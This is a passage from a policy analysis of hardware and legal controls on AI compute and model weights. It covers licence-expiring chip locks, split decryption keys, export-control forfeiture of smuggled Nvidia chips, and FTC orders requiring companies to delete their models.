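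A bank in Frankfurt is unlikely to fit recording equipment to its own servers, because it would risk its contract and reputation. A state laboratory could do so easily, and might think a frontier model worth far more effort. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat resistance to tampering, including attacks by governments, as an open research problem.

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should show when somebody has tampered with it, as equipment in international nuclear inspections does, but need not make tampering impossible. That standard suits a meter that counts how much computing a chip has done, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can discount the reading and start an investigation. It protects model weights much less, because by the time the developer sees the broken seal and refuses the next key, the operator may already have a readable copy and need no more keys.

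### The risk to lawful users

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thought the tractor story should alarm farmers. In Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (2022), he argued that if John Deere's authorised technicians can disable any machine anywhere, so can anyone who hacks, bribes or blackmails one of them. John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, was less worried. In *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), he said attackers would have to break into one of the big manufacturers and then go from farm to farm, which is an inefficient way to damage a country's food supply. He thought the ability to find and disable stolen equipment was good on the whole.

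Fulton's reply works less well for AI models. A developer's key server may approve every machine that runs its model, so one fault or intrusion there could stop all its customers within a day, without anyone having to go from bank to bank. An order from the developer's government, like the one that made Anthropic switch off two hosted models in June 2026, could have the same effect.

Companies may also cut off more people than the law requires, since the penalties for doing too little are worse. In October 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, told its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts. It had read a US executive order blocking dealings with the Venezuelan government as a ban on almost all business with the country. The designers and students affected had done nothing wrong. Three weeks later Adobe announced that it could continue serving Venezuela because the US government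 had granted it a licence.

Suppliers may use the same controls for commercial reasons, which O'Gara and colleagues count as an advantage of monitoring built into hardware. They give the example of customers who connected large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A government might accept a lock that stops smuggling but be less willing to accept one that also keeps chip prices high. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance, and call for rules on how third parties may obtain information and act on it.

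John Deere's software licence forbids owners and independent mechanics to modify the programs on its machines, so some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions to make repairs. Since 2015 a US copyright exemption has allowed owners to bypass software locks on vehicles, including tractors, for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification. A similar right for AI systems would protect a hospital whose supplier had wrongly cut it off. But smugglers could also use any tool that let the hospital remove the lock, so governments that rely on such locks are unlikely to permit one.

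Other safeguards keep the lock but limit who can use it. A contract can set out the grounds for cutting off a user and give the user notice and a right to recover data first. SAP had no such term, which helped Nayara in court, so suppliers have reason to write one and customers to read it closely. No contract can excuse a company from a sanctions law that binds it, though the notice period may give the user time to move elsewhere.

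A supplier can also promise to resist orders to suspend its services. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would put that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also planned to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the court challenge failed. Nayara lost access to its email three months later, but the promise covered only Europe, and no court had ordered Microsoft to suspend anything.

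For encrypted weights, the developer could split the key into three shares, held by itself, an independent agent and a trustee in the user's country. A well-known technique lets any two shares reconstruct the key inside the protected machine. The developer could not then cut off the user on its own, and a thief who stole one share could not reconstruct the key. If the developer and the agent were both American companies, however, one US government order could stop both from supplying their shares. Putting the agent in Switzerland would prevent that, but the US government would then have to persuade the Swiss agent or the local trustee to refuse as well, even when it had good grounds to stop a user, such as a bank secretly serving a barred military laboratory.

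Key shares held outside the developer also help if the developer goes bankrupt. If nobody paid for the key server, every customer's copy would become useless at the next renewal, but the agent and the trustee could use their shares to keep the bank's model running while the bank looked for a replacement.

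## Chips that stop computing when their licence is not renewed

If a developer stops sending a customer the keys to its model, the customer's server can still run other models. Some researchers want AI chips themselves to require a technical licence that expires, so that a smuggled chip could no longer run any model once someone refused to renew its licence. They call this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection between renewals. Researchers have published designs, but so far no working AI chip uses them.

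### How the countdown works

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 758 chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100 and each with such a lock. Every chip would repeat the same cycle:

1. The chip generates a long random number that it has not used before. The operator passes the number to the authority that issues licences, over the internet or, if the site is offline, on a memory stick.
2. The authority looks up the chip in its records. It might check who owns the chip, whether anyone has reported it missing, and whether the owner still has permission to use it.
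3. If it approves, the authority writes a short file containing the random number, the chip's identity and an allowance of time or work, and signs the file with a secret key.
4. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. It accepts the licence only if the signature is genuine and the random number is the one it has just generated. A copy of last month's licence, or of another chip's, is useless.
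5. The chip adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip works.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

The authority withdraws permission by not renewing the chip's licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a "deadman's switch". He prefers it to a remote off command because the command may never reach a chip that its holder has disconnected and nobody can locate.

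The designs differ in what the counter measures. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposes counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and they track running time closely. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in roughly a week. O'Gara and colleagues list other possible measures, including energy and the amount of data moved to and from memory. If the counter measures work, an idle chip uses none of its allowance, so a "30-day" licence could last two months at half use, although the total work would be the same.

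Designers must also choose what a chip does when its licence runs out. Ansari describes an earlier proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its normal speed. The 758 chips would then do about as much work as seven or eight H100s, enough to run a small model for a few users but not to train a large one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts every other job on the same system, and proposes adjustable limits on AI work instead. Such limits would do less harm to a hospital whose renewal was late, but any speed left to a smuggled chip is a permanent gain to the smuggler.

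### Firmware and built-in circuits

Petrie's 2024 design puts the lock in firmware, the low-level software a chip loads when it starts, because a manufacturer could add it quickly, perhaps within a year. In this version the authority numbers its licences, and the chip records the highest number it has used so that it won't accept the same file twice. The record must be in memory that nobody can reset to an earlier value, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. With 100 spare bits and one bit per licence, a chip with a working life of five years would need licences lasting about 18 days each. For chips without suitable memory, the design instead uses the random-number request, which the chip makes each time it starts.

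The lock works only if the chip refuses both firmware that its maker hasn't signed and older versions that lack the lock. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 can do both. But a single flawed signed release could permanently disable the lock on some chips, because owners who benefit from the flaw won't install the fix. Nvidia made a mistake of this kind in 2021, when it released a test driver that accidentally removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its gaming cards.

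Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of copies of the lock in the chip's circuitry. Each copy, called a security block, generates its own random numbers, checks its own licences and keeps its own counter. Each also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip, and stops when its allowance runs out. To use the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuitry next to them, and then do the same on every other chip.

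Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks store only the public key, so they contain no secret worth extracting. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, including some that use no cryptography, in case somebody finds a weakness in one kind.

His main aim is to stop a covert group with about $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. A government that openly takes possession of the chips would be harder to stop, and one that may have helped to design or manufacture them would be harder still. The chip doesn't exist, so nobody has tested these estimates by trying to break one.

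*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which would check everything going in and out. The processor could block the chip unless the owner regularly installed firmware updates, for example every three months. Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but it leaves a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this checking would slow the chip.

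### How much computing remains after a refusal

An authority that refuses to renew a licence still has to wait for the current one to run out. The 758 chips in the example are just enough to exceed BIS's threshold for renting to barred customers. Each can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at peak, so together they can perform

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

or about 6.5 × 10²² a day.

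Smugglers have to switch chips off to move them, and in both of Petrie's designs the unused allowance disappears when the power goes. The chips would therefore arrive needing new licences. Suppose the new holder gets 30-day licences on day 0 by pretending that the chips are still in Malaysia, and the authority discovers the truth on day 10. The chips can run for another 20 days, which allows

20 × 6.5 × 10²² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

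If the licences lasted 7 days, the holder would have renewed them on day 7 and they would expire on day 14. That leaves four days of computing, or about 2.6 × 10²³ operations.

| Licence length | Days left after discovery on day 10 | Operations left at peak | Renewals per chip each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | about 12 |
| 7 days | 4 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 52 |
| 1 day | up to 1 | up to 6.5 × 10²² | 365 |

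OpenAI needed about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. The 30-day licence therefore leaves enough computing to train four such models, and the 7-day licence slightly less than one. These figures are upper limits because real programs run well below a chip's peak speed. Even the 30-day total is only 1.3 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations BIS once used as its threshold for controlling model weights. The delay matters more if the holder is running a finished model, since 20 days is a long time to keep serving customers.

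Short licences help less when discovery is slow. In the example, the authority discovered the diversion on day 10, by which time the chips had performed up to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Switching from 30-day to 7-day licences would cut the total running time from 30 days to 14. If discovery had taken 200 days, the same change would cut it only from 210 days to 203, and the authority would gain far more from finding out sooner.

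Requiring fresh evidence for every renewal is one way to detect breaches sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the next generation of chips should have to prove their location to function. A chip that failed a location check would then lose its licence automatically, but a lawful chip with a bad connection might lose its licence too.

Once the authority or supplier knows that a chip was obtained in breach of export rules, it has a strong reason to stop renewing the chip's licence, because renewal would probably count as servicing the chip under General Prohibition 10.

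An operator can also prepare for a refusal by collecting licences in advance. For the firmware design, Petrie suggests that the authority issue new licences only after receiving signed proof that the chip has used its old ones.

### What frequent renewal costs

Lawful users need some protection against outages, and any protection they get is also available to a smuggler. If an operator renews a chip's 7-day licence when 3.5 days are left, and the chip adds the new 7 days to the remaining time, the chip will have between 3.5 and 10.5 days of computing time left. A lawful operator then has at least 3.5 days to repair a broken connection. A smuggler would also have between 3.5 and 10.5 days of use after the licence issuer decided to refuse renewal.

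Petrie recommends licences lasting several days so that there is time to restore communications, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But longer licences don't help after a power cut, because the chips' counters restart at zero. If a storm cut off a data centre's electricity and internet together, its chips could not work after the power returned until somebody delivered a new licence for each one.

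The issuing service would also have to sign a very large number of licences. If each of 10,000 blocks on a chip needs its own licence, renewing 100,000 chips once takes a billion signatures. A machine that signed 10,000 licences a second would take almost 28 hours. More machines would solve this, but each extra machine that can sign needs protection. A design in which one signature covered many blocks might also solve it. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem.

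If the service that issues licences failed for longer than users' reserve licences lasted, the stoppage would be expensive. If 100,000 chips each earn $2 an hour in rent, a day's stoppage would cost their owners $4.8 million, and customers whose services depend on the chips could lose much more.

Shortening licences from 30 days to 7 seems worthwhile for large data centres. In the example, it prevents 16 days of computing, about 10²⁴ operations, and still leaves time to fix most faults. The case for daily licences is much weaker because they would prevent at most a few more days of computing, and a fault lasting one night could stop every lawful user's chips.

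### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who steals the authority's secret key can issue unlimited licences to every chip that relies on it. In the built-in design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so the manufacturer can't change it afterwards. If every copy of the secret key were lost or destroyed, none of these chips could get another licence, and all of them would stop for good.

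To reduce these risks, Petrie would:

- use a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock all of them;
- keep the keys in hardware security modules, which are protected devices that sign messages without revealing the key;
- store encrypted backups in several places, under strict physical control;
- require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can issue a licence.

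Backups make a key harder to lose but give thieves more places to look. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, though it may also let a small number of holders switch off everybody's chips. The outcome depends on how many signatures a licence needs:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to forge licences | Holders who must refuse, or lose their keys, to stop all renewals |
|---|---|---|
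| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |

Requiring approval from two of three holders, as with the split decryption key for the bank's model, avoids giving any one holder a veto. In his firmware paper, Petrie mentions two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possible rule, which would be six of nine. Any four holders could then block renewals, so it would matter a great deal whether four of them were close allies.

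Ansari rates joint approval by several parties as speculative. One open question is what should happen when a party doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, a cyberattack on a few parties could shut down lawful data centres, but if it counts as consent, the same attack could help a smuggler keep chips running.

Sharing out the licence key doesn't protect the firmware design if someone steals the manufacturer's separate key for signing firmware, or persuades an employee to misuse it. They could then produce firmware without the lock. Petrie also thinks the manufacturer shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because refusing its own customers would be bad publicity. The manufacturer could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

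### The argument over disabling chips

Supporters of the lock argue that export controls lose most of their force once a chip has left the seller. With the lock, a stolen chip would soon stop working, and smugglers would have to keep lying to the authority to get renewals, so illegal chips should be worth less to both thieves and smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues add that the United States might not need to extend its controls to countries such as Malaysia if it could deactivate any chips that went missing there. Petrie suggests that manufacturers might be allowed to sell to customers whom the rules now exclude.

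The lock would be less effective when a lawful data centre serves a barred customer, because it disables chips and the customer only rents computing time. Suppose an operator in Norway with 4,000 H100s rents 800 of them to a Chinese-owned tenant without the required permission. If the authority stopped renewing the licences for those 800 chips, the operator could move the tenant to others. The authority would have to threaten to shut down the whole site, including chips used by tenants who had done nothing wrong.

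Some supporters want to use the lock for much more than combating smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training AI models above a set amount of computing. Petrie writes that regulators could delay licences more broadly if a frontier system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. Such powers would make the lock more useful in an emergency, but they would also let the authority stop users who hadn't broken any rule.

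Nvidia opposes the idea. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it says its chips do not and should not have these features. It calls kill switches a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also lists uses of its processors, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

Part of Nvidia's argument does not apply to the published designs. Nvidia objects to secret functions that let an outsider access a chip, whereas offline licensing would be public and the chip would need no open connection. The lock would not have to be in every processor either. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could leave out the processors in medical scanners.

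Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is much stronger. One attack on the licensing service could stop every user, as with a developer's key server. The backups and multiple key holders Petrie proposes make this less likely, but chips would still depend on the service, because the lock works only if they need it.

Nvidia also points to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. His result is good evidence that determined users may get round a control in their own hardware, but weaker evidence that the government's access would have helped hackers.

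Chinese authorities object to the possibility that somebody abroad could switch off chips in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company sells in China. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that Nvidia's chips have mature "remote shutdown technologies". The regulator attributed this claim to American AI experts and asked Nvidia for an explanation under three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted by Fortune (2025), denied that its chips had any "backdoors" that would let someone control them remotely.

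By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Besides its security concerns, Beijing may have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Still, it would probably be more hostile to a chip that openly had a shutdown function than it was to the H20, whose maker denied that the chip had one.

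The lock is designed to let a foreign authority stop the chips, and the Chinese government would be right to think that one could. This weakens Petrie's suggestion that the lock could open up new sales, at least in China. Giving China one of several keys might help, but the other holders could still refuse a renewal together. A veto over such refusals would let China protect a smuggler. Ansari says that supporters have proposed sharing control among independent countries but haven't worked out the details, and he rates remote disabling as politically speculative because of concerns about sovereignty.

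The US Congress has so far limited itself to tracking chips. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require tracking within a year of enactment. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, presents Nvidia's own tracking plan as a possible answer to some lawmakers' concerns. Disabling chips would require another law, like the one Representative Foster has in mind.

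### What exists so far

Ansari's April 2026 survey gives the most useful ratings. He rates ideas "requires R&D" if they are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build them.

| Technology | State |
|---|---|
| Paid licences that unlock features of an ordinary server processor | Commercial product from Intel, called Intel On Demand |
| Signed firmware and remote attestation on AI chips | Built into Nvidia's H100 |
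| Licence checks that build on those existing features | Published design; near-term |
| Licence checks that can resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the circuit | Published design; requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Published design; requires R&D |
| Approval by several governments before a chip can run | Speculative |

Intel's product shows that a processor can check a licence and change what it does, but not that the check would survive an attack. Its customers are businesses that want an extra feature and can pay for it, while a smuggler who has spent millions on chips has a much stronger reason to defeat the check.

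Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could build a first version of the firmware lock in about three months and a sturdier one in six. Two years later there was still no public prototype, but that doesn't prove he was wrong about the engineering. Nvidia's chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so outside researchers can't install their own version on an H100 to test it, and Nvidia doesn't want to build one.

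Locks in the circuit would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If a company started in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. He also warns that by then advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, as the plan requires.

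### Chips already sold

The built-in design relies on thousands of security blocks that cannot be added to a finished chip, so it could never work on the H100s and B200s in use today. The firmware lock could in principle work on them, but only if the owner installed it and set the chip to reject older firmware.

Lawful owners might agree to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require it, or give owners who install it favourable treatment when they next buy chips, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners could then use a signed report from the chip to prove that they had installed the update.

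Smugglers have no warranty and don't apply to BIS for their next order. An operator in China that has been running smuggled chips for two years can keep its current firmware, and Nvidia cannot replace it remotely. If new chips had locks, older chips without them would probably become more valuable on the black market.

*The Closing Window* therefore treats existing chips differently from new ones. It recommends that governments find existing stockpiles, at home and abroad, and improve their enforcement against smuggling. It also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that more chips stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can track. These measures could show an authority where the unlocked chips are, but it would still need power over the building or the company that runs them to stop them.

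## Seizure, forfeiture and orders to delete a model

Seizing a smuggled chip is the surest way to stop someone running it. US agents can do this while the chip is still in the country, but abroad they need the local authorities to act. Model weights can be in many places at once, so the nearest equivalent to seizure is an order to delete them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has obtained several such orders against companies that built models on data they had no right to use.

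### How the government comes to own a chip

In May 2025, agents investigating a smuggling network visited a warehouse in New Jersey. According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement, they saw workers relabelling Nvidia chips with the name "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. The agents detained the chips and moved them to a government facility.

Agents can detain goods only while they investigate. To keep the chips, the government has to seize them and then win forfeiture, which makes it the owner. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a judge can order forfeiture when sentencing a convicted smuggler. The government can also bring a civil case against the chips themselves, under customs law or a 1917 statute on unlawful exports.

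| | Criminal forfeiture | Civil forfeiture under the customs law or 1917 statute |
|---|---|---|
| What the government needs | A conviction, and a link between the property and the crime | Probable cause to believe that someone exported the goods unlawfully or tried to; a claimant must then disprove it |
| What it can take | The convicted person's interest in the goods, in things used for the crime and in the proceeds | The goods, whoever owns them |
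| What an innocent owner can do | Claim the property in court | Ask the agency for leniency |

Customs law generally lets the seizing agency complete a civil forfeiture without a court if the goods are worth $500,000 or less and nobody claims them. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 AI servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, forfeiture of two servers would need a judge.

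The 1917 statute also covers goods that have already left the country. A US court can order the forfeiture of servers in Shenzhen, but the order achieves nothing unless Chinese officials enforce it. The statute is hard to apply when a foreign data centre rents lawfully imported chips to a barred customer, because nobody exported those chips unlawfully.

### What the smuggling cases have recovered

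The New Jersey chips were part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, together equal to roughly a third of the chips' value.

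The Wire China reports that two other men charged in the investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that Yuan discussed inventing a story to get detained chips released, so agencies have reason to be careful when people ask for their goods back.

On the day prosecutors announced the case, the US government said it would allow H200 sales to China. The judge, Kenneth Hoyt, told prosecutors to hand over White House records on the new policy. He dropped that demand in June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, the former export prosecutor Liz Cannon suggests that a licensing officer could testify that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time. An acquittal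 would end any criminal forfeiture against the two men, but the government could still seek forfeiture of the chips in a civil case.

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with buying chips through Janford Realtor, a company that never handled any real estate. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says that 400 A100 chips reached China. Agents stopped 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers containing H100s from getting there. The indictment seeks forfeiture of the 50 H200s, as items someone intended to export unlawfully. The 400 A100s, each with a TPP of 4,992, had about two and a half times the combined computing power of the 50 H200s.

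The largest case concerns servers reportedly made by Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. Prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of them, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They say the broker Willy Sun and others put dummy servers in a warehouse before a Commerce Department inspection and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers. Sun has pleaded guilty. Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large.

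With many of those servers out of reach, the government will probably have to take money instead. If a convicted smuggler has sold or hidden property that was subject to forfeiture, a US judge can order them to forfeit other property worth the same amount. Two of Sun's bank accounts are frozen and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Taking his money may punish Sun, but the servers can still be used to train models in China.

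### Innocent buyers and lenders

Suppose a dealer in California buys 27 servers for $7.6 million, using a $5 million bank loan secured on them. The dealer plans to smuggle them to China, but the bank does not know this. Agents seize the servers at the port, and a jury convicts the dealer.

In the criminal case, the bank has 30 days after notice of the forfeiture to file a claim. It wins if its right to the servers existed before the crime, or if it gave value in good faith without reasonable cause to suspect that they could be forfeited. Courts generally treat a secured lender as a buyer for this purpose. If the government sells the servers for $6 million, the bank should recover its $5 million and the government should keep the rest. A supplier with only an unpaid invoice would usually get nothing. A cloud company that paid the dealer a fair price for two of the servers before the arrest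 could make the same good-faith claim.

The bank is in a much weaker position in a civil case. Congress created a defence for innocent owners in 2000, but it doesn't apply to forfeitures under customs law or the 1917 statute, the laws prosecutors would use for smuggled chips. The Constitution doesn't protect the bank either. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a car although one of its owners, the driver's wife, knew nothing of his crime. The bank would have to petition the agency for leniency, which the agency can refuse. That seems hard on a lender that made reasonable checks, especially when the servers never left the country and selling them lawfully would cover the debt.

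The owner of a data centre in Malaysia who bought smuggled servers in good faith is safer from forfeiture, because American agents can't simply remove the servers. But once the owner learns that they were smuggled, General Prohibition 10 makes it unlawful to keep using them.

Chips lose value quickly, so delay hurts everyone with a claim to them. Federal rules let a judge order a sale before the case ends if the property is deteriorating or costs too much to store. The court then holds the money until it decides who should have it.

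### Four FTC orders to delete models

The FTC's best-known orders were against companies that built or ran their own models and illegally collected or used personal information. The orders did not concern stolen weights or smuggled chips.

| Order | The wrong | What the company had to delete | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | An app told Facebook users it would not collect identifying information, then did | The data, and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it even in part | FTC Act ban on deceptive practices; the company did not respond |
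| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data from users who had not consented, and models developed even partly with users' biometric data | FTC Act ban on deceptive practices; settlement |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data, unless parents consented, and models developed even partly with it | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act; court-approved settlement |
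| Rite Aid, 2023 | A pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Customers' images, and data, models or algorithms derived from them | FTC Act ban on unfair practices; court-approved settlement |

The FTC relied mainly on the companies' word that they had complied. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to delete its models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the images, or models made from them, to delete their copies. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, but the FTC would still need a former employee, a leaked file or an inspection to discover the lie. Cambridge Analytica had already gone into insolvency and did not contest the case, so its order is little evidence of how a functioning company would comply.

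Everalbum lost less than the deletion order suggests. By then its business was selling face recognition under the name Paravision, and the company said that its latest model used none of the app's photos. A company can accept deletion much more easily when it already has a replacement built without the disputed data.

No court has ruled on whether the FTC could force a company to delete a model if the company contested the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions doesn't let it recover money for consumers, because Congress wrote that power to stop present or future violations. A company might argue that an order to delete a finished model punishes past conduct. The FTC could reply that the company still profits from the data each time it runs the model, which seems the better argument while the model is still in use.

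The FTC may also be less willing to seek orders to delete models. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, citing the administration's plan to remove burdens on AI.

### Powers over stolen weights and models trained on smuggled chips

The FTC's orders would not easily cover an intruder who copies a closed model, because the victim is a company that can sue for itself and consumers may not have been deceived. The developer has a better route in trade-secret law, which also lets a court order steps to protect the secret, such as deleting the file. If a US court convicts the thief, federal law lets the judge order stolen trade-secret material forfeited and destroyed.

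For a model trained on smuggled chips, the FTC's powers fit even less well, because the developer may have collected its data lawfully and told its users the truth. Export law fits better, because forfeiture after a conviction extends to property traceable to the gross proceeds of the violation, and a prosecutor could argue that the model is what the developer gained from its crime. But "proceeds" more naturally means the money a smuggler receives, and the prosecutor would first have to convict the developer, which may have no presence in the United States.

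The comparison with Everalbum also has a weakness, because training data shapes what a model learns, while chips only do the arithmetic. A face-recognition model might perform worse without the photos, but the same program running on lawful chips would have produced much the same weights. A regulator could reply that the model might not exist without the smuggled chips. That argument is strong if the company used them for all of its training, but weak if it used them for a twentieth of it.

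Agents who seize a company's servers may find a copy of the model's weights, but the company can keep running the model from a backup.

### Copies, descendants and customers

Suppose the developer wins in court against the Boston startup that built its medical transcription service on stolen weights. By then the startup has the original file, three backups, a fine-tuned medical version, and a smaller model distilled from that version to run on doctors' phones.

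An order to delete "the stolen weights" would clearly cover the original and its backups. A good lawyer would dispute whether it covered the fine-tuned version, in which nearly every weight has changed slightly. The phone model contains none of the original weights. Wording like that of the Everalbum order, which covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with the tainted material, would include all of them, but it could also cover a spelling checker trained on the service's old transcripts. A sensible order would name the known files, cover any model that starts from the stolen weights or was trained mainly on their output, and let the startup ask the judge about the rest.

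A company that misused data may instead be able to retrain its model without the forbidden records, or try "unlearning", which adjusts the finished model to remove their influence. Retraining is reliable but expensive. Unlearning is cheaper, but researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further training. Neither option helps the startup, because no version of the stolen weights is lawful for it to use.

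The hospitals that use the service have done nothing wrong, and an order that took effect the same night could leave doctors without their notes. The judge could let the startup serve existing customers for 90 days while it moves them to another model, ban it from taking new customers, and require it to pay its income from existing customers into a court account. The developer would lose little by waiting, and the startup would have no reason to delay.

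### How to prove that a model is gone

An inspector can verify, within limits, that a machine has erased a file. Suppose the startup's server can store 8 terabytes. The inspector disconnects it from the internet and other machines and fills all of its storage with random data, which can't be compressed. The inspector then sends a new random number and asks for a hash computed from that number and all the data. If a 140-gigabyte model were still on the server, 140 gigabytes of the random data would not fit, and the server could not compute the right hash. Sending the data over a 10-gigabit connection would take about an hour and three quarters.

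This test works only if the inspector knows how much storage the server really has, and it cannot detect copies on other machines. Someone who had copied the weights to a portable disk beforehand would still pass.

With encrypted weights it is enough to destroy every copy of the decryption key, unless somebody has kept a readable copy of the weights.

Proving that a model has been deleted therefore mostly means proving what the startup did. An independent examiner can search the startup's storage accounts, compare them with its backup records, question its engineers, and run the tests for copied models on any service it launches later. The developer can reasonably ask the startup to pay for this. In return, the startup should be able to insist that the examiner not share patient records or the startup's secrets with the developer.

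### What courts have done with generative models

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered the destruction of a widely used generative model, though copyright owners have asked for it. US law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, and The New York Times sought such an order against OpenAI's GPT models in its 2023 lawsuit.

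Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors over pirated books without having to delete any model. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. These terms fit a federal judge's earlier ruling, in June 2025, that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

European judges disagree about whether a model can be an infringing copy. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty Images' photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could repeat, and ordered the company to stop, though OpenAI could appeal. A court that follows the London reasoning will struggle to order a model's destruction under copyright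 law, even if the training was unlawful.

The music company Warner came closer to ending a model in its November 2025 settlement with the song generator Suno, which said it would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Retiring a model ends public use of it but does not necessarily delete it.

### Deletion or payment

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because the company had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception". He and others would say that if a company could simply pay afterwards, anyone with enough money could choose to break the law.

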